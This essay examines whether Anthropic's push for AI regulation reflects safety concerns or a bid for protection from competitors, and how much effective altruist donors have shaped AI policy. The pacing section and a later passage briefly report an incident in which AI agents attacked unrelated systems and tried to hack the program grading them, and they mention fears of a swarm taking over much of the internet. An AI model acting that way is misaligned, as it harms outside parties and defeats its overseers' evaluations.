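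Safety can also help sell a product. The export program requires every full package to include security measures, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick advertises American AI as "trusted". A government choosing a system for its hospitals has good reason to ask whether anyone independent has tested it. If American companies followed good safety rules, a larger American market share would spread those rules to more of the world, which gives cautious people a reason to care about market share too.

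## Do AI companies that call for regulation want safety or protection from competitors?

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell AI and call for limits on it, and critics suspect them of regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because governments can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping newcomers out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not approved a new major carrier since 1938. The airlines followed licensing closely because they gained a lot from it, while each passenger lost too little from higher fares to have a reason to study it.

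Another economist, Bruce Yandle, described in 1983 how such rules win public support. In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the bans too, because they removed legal competitors for one day a week. Politicians could help the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' reasons.

Andreessen applied this idea to AI in June 2023, in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. SiliconANGLE (2023) summarized his "Baptists" as people spreading moral panic about AI and his "Bootleggers" as those who would make money from regulation. He expected the Bootleggers to win and form a cartel.

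Andreessen's evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers supported as a way to prevent another banking crisis. He said the big banks had co-opted it and were now much larger than in 2008. The banks did grow, but their size alone doesn't show that they captured the law. Some of the growth came from buying failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed, and the law put its heaviest requirements on the largest banks.

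Andreessen also counted many safety researchers as bootleggers because they receive salaries or grants to warn about AI. The same standard would include scientists who are paid to study the harms of smoking.

### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he expressed optimism about what AI could do and fear of what it might become. He compared people looking at AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair, but Clark thought AI really was a "mysterious creature" and that it was dangerous to pretend otherwise.

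Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark said he found the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei said in a public statement that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said he would prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

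Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's influence on the states. Legislators in all fifty introduced AI bills that year, many on subjects such as deepfakes that have little to do with Anthropic's warnings. But Anthropic had publicly fought a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, so it did help preserve their ability to pass such bills. Amodei's point about customers doesn't rule out a desire for protection from competitors, because a company can want startups to buy its models without wanting them to build competing ones.

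### What Anthropic has to gain

Anthropic's financial interest in the rules has grown sharply since that exchange. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in about 13.5 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was higher still, at almost $17 billion, according to an amended filing cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the previous twelve months.

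PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the share of enterprise coding held by the company's programming tool, Claude Code, at 54%, although the figure depends on what counts as enterprise coding. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83. Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic has good reason to want protection from competitors, because its lead is not secure. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it rented computing power at short notice and matched donations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that it had struggled against OpenAI that quarter. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and nearly half its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft,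 which also compete with it. It has also signed about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

Anthropic's legal structure gives it some freedom to put safety before profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But this structure doesn't require the company to accept any particular loss for safety, and Mowshowitz pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

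### Why a worried company builds AI

Some of Anthropic's early staff had ties to EA, and many people there fear the technology they sell. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains that he builds it anyway because he believes a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice.

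Amodei wants Anthropic to be at the frontier because a leading company can influence others more. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into two races, one toward safety and one toward superintelligence. He added that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks this works less well.

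There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safety measures to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. But nobody has measured whether the benefits of the copied safeguards outweighed the harm from the faster race. Acting on the argument would also make Anthropic's owners rich. The argument could still be right, but this financial interest is a reason to want better evidence than Amodei's own impressions.

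### The pacing plan

By September 2026 Amodei thought setting an example was no longer enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons:

- AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.
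- In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

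1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

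Amodei proposed a law on November 30. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Government agencies, or testers they license, could block releases and training runs. Parekh called this "something close to a license to train".

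### Looking for the motive

This company is asking for something like a licensing system, which Andreessen would expect from a company seeking protection from competitors. A company that feared a catastrophe might ask for the same thing, so evidence about motive has to come from cases where the two explanations predict different behavior.

| | A company that wants safety | A company that wants protection |
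|---|---|---|
| Should competitors have to obey the rule? | Yes | Yes |
| Are small companies exempt? | Yes, unless they can build dangerous models | No, if they might become competitors |
| Does the rule constrain the company itself? | Yes, even at a real cost | Only where it already complies |
| What about state laws and lawsuits? | Keep them if they reduce risk | Replace them with one easier rule |
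| What does it do before there is a law? | Accepts some costs alone | Waits |

Critics often treat an AI company's call for common rules as proof of regulatory capture. But a careful company may sincerely want its competitors bound too, since they could overtake it if it stopped alone. A common rule also protects the leader. If Anthropic were two months ahead and every company waited three months, it would still be two months ahead afterward.

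Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel could promise its members the same thing. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company asking everyone to slow down was in the lead.

### Do the rules spare small companies?

State laws are a better test because their terms are public. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, while smaller developers have lighter duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

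New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same $500 million threshold but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

These thresholds are strong evidence against Sacks's charge, at least as it applies to these laws. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $500 million about every three days. A startup that builds an app on top of Claude doesn't train a frontier model, so these duties don't apply to it.

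The laws could still favor the largest companies over those just above the revenue threshold, including any that are growing into serious challengers. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year, which is probably high for rules that mostly require documents and reports. That is 4% of revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, but about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

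Anthropic's main competitors are OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers, not startups. The tighter chip controls that Amodei wants would slow the Chinese developers, and a power to block releases could heavily burden any company that publishes its models' weights. There are safety reasons for both policies, but protection from these competitors would benefit Anthropic most.

Exempting small companies can also make a rule less safe. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest federal supervision, from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it collapsed in 2023 and set off a wider panic. A company with little revenue could likewise train a dangerous model, and the compute threshold will miss more such models as developers learn to build capable ones with less computing. The exemption is good evidence about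 motive, but it doesn't prove that the cutoff is set at the right level.

### Would the rules constrain Anthropic?

SB 53 constrains Anthropic only slightly, because the company was already publishing a safety policy and test results. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, so the endorsement is weak evidence about its motives.

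Anthropic was more hesitant about SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The company asked lawmakers to remove a planned new regulator and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had happened. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs but did not fully endorse it. Anthropic might have welcomed the regulator if it wanted barriers to competitors, and might have accepted the tougher enforcement if it put safety above everything else.

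The law Amodei now proposes would constrain Anthropic far more. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that the company's core plan is to "close the loop", or have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if it fails. The 60-to-90-day wait would slow that plan. Amodei also wants to stop models that reach dangerous abilities without matching safeguards. The leading company would usually reach that point first, so stopping its model would give others time to catch up. He prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer. Anthropic also has a financial reason to prefer it, because it has $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing.

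Amodei's position on state laws and lawsuits fits poorly with the theory that AI companies want regulation to protect them from competitors. An industry seeking protection often asks for one national law that overrides stricter state laws and shields compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states can go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

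### Does it accept costs that competitors avoid?

In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could drive customers away even if it wins. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's split with the government and said the agreement contained similar limits.

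Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic expects its views may bring investigations or enforcement that its competitors avoid, and that it plans to keep advocating them anyway. This weakens the claim that Anthropic mainly wants regulatory capture, since a company that hopes to shape the rules needs influence over the people who write them. Anthropic may be counting on a friendlier government later, or on customers and recruits who admire its stand, but either would be a slow and risky way to beat OpenAI.

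Other evidence casts doubt on Anthropic's commitment to safety. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that stopping would not help if other companies continued. Nolan reports that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1, Anthropic's filing to go public, that the company would not slow development on its own beyond letting in the evaluators.

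Anthropic did go further a month later. When Amodei proposed his law, he also announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and hold back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It would also move more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

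Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial delay. But he called the steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to impose. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect the steps to hurt the company much. Pure self-interest adequately explains the endorsement of SB 53, but it explains the Pentagon dispute poorly and is a strained explanation for a delay that competitors haven't agreed to match.

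### OpenAI's changes of position

In May 2023, when ChatGPT had made OpenAI the clear leader, Altman urged the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. He said the rules shouldn't burden smaller companies. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then, OpenAI had also asked the Trump administration for protection from state laws.

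OpenAI has since partly returned to its earlier position. Altman responded favorably to Amodei's first pacing essay, and on November 30, 2026, he and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh noted that their essay included no role for government, waiting period or means of enforcement.

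The bootlegger theory fits the OpenAI of 2023, a market leader asking for licenses. It fits the OpenAI of 2025 less well, because the company then called licenses disastrous, which it would not have done if it had wanted them as a barrier to competitors. OpenAI has mostly favored rules in general and resisted the particular ones that were about to apply to it. Its position also changed with the government's when the Trump administration, which was hostile to AI rules, replaced the Biden administration, which was open to them. Anthropic, by contrast, demanded tougher rules while the government was attacking it.

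### The opponents' interests

Companies and investors who want fewer rules have money at stake too. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many AI companies, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anyone who distrusts safety researchers because of their salaries should also distrust Andreessen because of his returns on AI investments.

His firm says it speaks for "Little Tech", meaning startups. If so, it should object much less to rules that spare startups, while an investor protecting its largest holdings would object anyway. When California adopted SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that the law took account of startups but still objected, partly because he thought the federal government should lead. His objection is consistent with defending large companies, but also with a sincere belief that fifty sets of rules would be worse than one. The second explanation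 would be more convincing if the firm backed a federal law with duties as strong as SB 53's.

Nvidia's interest is simpler because, as Parekh pointed out, a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for its chips. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, rejected Amodei's call for pacing, while the heads of several AI companies welcomed it. Sacks had interests of his own. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 449 investments he held in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and he denied any conflict of interest.

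None of them has clearly given up business for their principles, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon dispute. But people who argue against restraint have fewer chances to make such a sacrifice, so its absence is weaker evidence against their sincerity than it would be against Anthropic's. Both sides also spend heavily on elections, so neither is disinterested.

### A good rule can have a selfish supporter

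Andreessen himself wrote that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that people should judge both groups' arguments on their merits. He was right, although he then questioned the motives of people who fear extinction and called their movement a cult. Even if a rule's supporters are greedy, it prevents the same harm, costs the same to comply with and discourages the same competition.

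Regulation can benefit both a company and the public, as it did with the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying it, resisted regulation for years. In 1986, when it was developing substitutes it could sell, DuPont supported international limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 helped DuPont's new business, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

A company's motives matter when the public has to take its word for something. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A company that profits from alarm might warn you 90% of the time if the danger is real and 80% of the time if it isn't, so its warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%. If warning you would cost the company money, it might do so 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, so its warning should raise your estimate to 40%. These numbers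 are invented, but they show why a self-interested warning is weak evidence of danger, though not evidence of safety, and why it matters whether Anthropic's positions cost it money.

The public has less need to trust companies' motives when outsiders can check their claims. This is the best argument for Amodei's evaluators, and also a reason to be careful about who chooses them. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. An evaluator who depends on Anthropic for access and future work has a reason to judge it leniently. A law could reduce that problem by having the government license evaluators, assign them to companies and publish its reasons whenever it blocks a model.

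## How much influence have effective altruists had on AI policy?

People who distrust Anthropic's motives often distrust the donors and advisers around it too. In November 2025, David Sacks wrote on X that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured by what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with AI catastrophe. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

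Sacks thinks the ultimate aim is "Global AI Governance", which he described in a post as "a massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions". Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, quotes the post and treats it as a conspiracy theory, although he also dislikes EA.

The charge against effective altruists is stronger without the claim of a conspiracy, because nobody involved has to lie or follow orders. A few donors who fear that AI could kill everyone pay for research on how that might happen. They also pay to train people who may share that fear and to place them in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, and they fund groups that campaign for laws. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is also funding news stories about AI. A senator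 who hears the same warning from a think tank, an aide and a newspaper might think that independent experts agree, even though the same few people paid for much of what the senator heard.

This argument combines several claims, and critics often treat proof of one as proof of the rest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The donors fund the work | Grant records |
| The people they fund share their beliefs | What those people thought before the money arrived, and what people without such funding think |
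| The network has access to officials | Jobs, meetings and requests for advice |
| The network controls policy | Decisions that officials would not otherwise have made, and that survive opposition |

### One very large donor

Weiss-Blatt named Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy, as "by far" the largest donor. It advises Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential but "poses some unprecedented risks", and that the organization supports nonpartisan work to manage them.

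*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its commitments over the three years would total about $1.5 billion, more than Weiss-Blatt had traced to all donors combined.

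Weiss-Blatt says the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular blog about EA, told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". The organizations on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate. Still, hundreds of groups can make their own decisions and depend on a few people's opinion of what is worth funding. The funder Coefficient Giving's own account mostly supports Weiss-Blatt's "top down" description. When it thinks an organization should exist and doesn't, it sees it as "part of our jobs to help create it". A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him start an AI safety institute.

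Open Philanthropy warned in 2017 that providing a high proportion of an organization's funding may make it "dependent on us and accountable primarily to us". It was less worried about this with OpenAI, which had other backers, than with its other grantees in the field.

Most of the money that Coefficient Giving describes goes to research. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization working on AI alignment, and more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years.

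Either tech companies or effective altruists can appear to be the much bigger spender, depending on which sums are compared. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of that year's fellowship, which trained people for AI and biosecurity policy jobs, at $2.9 million. But in 2024, Meta reported about $24 million in federal lobbying and OpenAI about $1.8 million, compared with Open Philanthropy's $168 million for AI safety.

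None of these comparisons is fair. The companies' figures cover lobbying on every subject, including taxes and antitrust, but leave out advertising and gifts to think tanks. Coefficient Giving's figures mostly cover spending on scientists and computers, and seem to leave out its separate program on AI policy. Both sets of figures leave out election spending. The technology companies have a large advantage in direct lobbying, while Coefficient Giving has few rivals in funding independent research on AI catastrophe. This research can also shape policy, because officials depend on others for their facts.

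### How the donors hoped to influence government

Open Philanthropy has publicly acknowledged wanting influence. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* opens with a story from the breakup of the Soviet Union. In 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to meet Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and one of the researchers, Ash Carter, then helped draft a law to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013, the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy said that stories like this inspire its own grants.

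Sacks complains about a process in which a donor pays an expert, the expert meets a senator, and the senator writes a law. The Nunn-Lugar program came about in the same way, and few people regard it as a scandal, so the process can't be the whole objection. It matters whether officials know who is paying and whether they also hear from people who disagree.

Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that it had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Many went to established institutions such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Wilson Center. One went to George Mason University for Robin Hanson, an economist known for doubting that a sudden AI takeover is likely.

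At that time Open Philanthropy didn't know whether it wanted more regulation. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or increase it by shifting AI development to countries with lower standards. Open Philanthropy illustrated the problem with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect, which makes it worth 40 units on average. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth only 20. So Open Philanthropy concentrated on research, training and advice, along with a few goals it was more confident about, such as better ways to check that advanced AI is reliable. Its views may have hardened since, but the network doesn't seem to have begun with a plan for world government.

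### The OpenAI grant and Anthropic's family ties

Open Philanthropy's best-known attempt to gain influence was inside a company. In March 2017 it recommended giving OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the work the money would fund. It adds that if powerful AI arrived sooner than expected, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks.

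Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These are unusually close ties between a donor and the staff of an organization it funds, and disclosing them didn't remove the conflict of interest.

The grant got Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board but no lasting control. Karnofsky gave up the seat after the Amodeis left to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked for him, joined the board and lost her seat in the 2023 crisis over Sam Altman's firing.

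Landau-Taylor thinks the movement's main achievement was to speed up AI, because the people warning about superintelligence persuaded entrepreneurs that it was possible and worth building. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met the company's founder at an event held by an institute that warned about AI, and Tallinn was another early backer. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped to found OpenAI later that year. Similar companies might have appeared anyway, since neural networks were improving quickly and Google was investing heavily. But if Landau-Taylor is even partly right, effective altruists have influenced the AI industry more than AI policy, and in the opposite direction from the one Sacks describes.

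Anthropic's early funding came largely from people connected to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. FTX invested $500 million the next year, and its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025.

Landau-Taylor wrote that the couple's household had overseen billions of dollars in grants and "separately controls Anthropic". The first claim is fair, at least for Karnofsky, but the second is exaggerated, because Anthropic's founders hold their majority of votes as a group. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it was somewhat outdated. Some effective altruists found this evasive because she is married to a founder of the movement's largest grantmaker. Her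 denial may be sincere, but people can share a movement's friends, donors and worries without identifying with its label.

The ties can still create conflicts of interest. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer stops him from profiting personally, but if the charity keeps the shares, it has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Nobody has shown that these ties affected Redwood's findings.

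Much more money may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described a possible $40 billion a year that depended on two companies going public. Pirate Wires, in *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*, expects many newly rich AI employees to give through a small group of EA-aligned organizations, including Coefficient Giving. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz already have much of their wealth tied up in AI. The people Sacks accuses of trying to hold AI back would therefore have less to spend if they succeeded. Some effective altruists worry that this dependence will make the movement too gentle with AI companies.

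### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's account of that report, the three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI models. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government.

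Open Philanthropy had publicly invited applications for its fellowship, although Lazzaro called this influence covert. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate nonprofit, took over the program after the first group of fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had always run it independently of Open Philanthropy. Horizon gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, and then fellows and offices choose each other. Zwetsloot said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policies. Its other supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

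Zwetsloot's answer addresses direct orders to fellows better than it addresses who becomes a fellow. Someone who already worries about AI catastrophe is more likely to apply to a program that Open Philanthropy started, and an office short of technical staff may be glad to have anyone qualified. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. An office could reduce the problem by telling the public who pays each fellow and keeping fellows away from bills their funders have campaigned for.

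In 2023, Politico's sources feared that the fellows' talk of distant catastrophe would distract Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately, while Sacks thinks the same network wants too many rules. Both could be partly right, since the network might favor some kinds of regulation and neglect others, but each complaint makes the other less likely to be entirely right.

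The fellowships are good evidence of access. Evidence of control would be a provision that a senator adopted only because of a fellow. Blumenthal's licensing plan, which Congress never passed, is a poor candidate because Altman had recommended licensing that May to a Senate panel chaired by Blumenthal.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

The evidence of influence is better for President Biden's executive order on AI, because Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, said that RAND had contributed to it. RAND is a large research organization that advises the government. Matheny had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He then led Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy launched with $55 million over five years, according to a copy of the grant page at Granted AI. He worked on technology in Biden's White House before becoming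 head of RAND in 2022.

The order, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Shortly before the signing, Matheny told a meeting at RAND that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a forthcoming White House action. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a much larger part in drafting the order than the public knew, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

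In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz accused RAND of an "outsized role" and said the order would protect powerful AI companies. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson said RAND had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has also denied that Matheny personally had any role in writing the order. Ben Buchanan, who came from Georgetown to advise Biden on AI, told the Washington Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

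The size and timing of the gifts limit how much they could have influenced Biden's order. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for technology policy training and research, less than 2% of the more than $300 million RAND takes in each year, mostly from government. A larger gift of $10.5 million, which Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates to October 2023, came in the month Biden signed the order, too late to pay for much of the work behind it. The beliefs and contacts Matheny had before he came to RAND probably mattered more than either gift.

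Others besides RAND wanted the government to know about dangerous models. In July 2023, leading AI companies had already promised the White House to test their models before release and share information about risks. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that the president became more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Much of the order dealt with workers, privacy, discrimination and immigration, which were not priorities of Open Philanthropy's AI program.

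Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in the drafting in detail and to list relevant meetings, grants and staff, according to Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). This is the right kind of evidence, but comparing RAND's recommendations with the final text would be more informative. It would be a strong example of influence if the White House copied the reporting rules from RAND, but if it chose among similar suggestions from several groups, RAND's part was ordinary policy advice.

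President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Open Philanthropy continued to fund RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million that May, partly for a research center on China. Two months later the administration published its AI Action Plan. If the network had controlled federal AI policy, it would not have lost the order, its main achievement, so easily.

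### California's SB 1047

The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was also used in SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in February 2024. In its final form, the bill applied to models that exceeded the threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

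Three groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $9 million from Open Philanthropy. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, credits an EA career program with turning him toward AI safety but has denied being an advocate for EA. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group that began by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions, and Economic Security California Action, better known for supporting guaranteed incomes. EA money therefore helped pay for the campaign, but some of the sponsors had come to AI from other causes.

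Support for the bill was broader still, and included Hinton, Bengio, Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. They argued that companies had already promised to do most of what it required, but that competition might lead them to break those promises if no one could enforce them.

Meta, Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill. So did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The opponents made several arguments:

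- Developers might stop publishing their models' weights if they could be liable for what other people did with them.
- The law should regulate harmful uses, because nobody can foresee every use of a general tool.
- A patchwork of state laws would be hard to follow and could drive companies out of California.
- Concern about hypothetical catastrophes would distract from existing harms, such as deepfakes.

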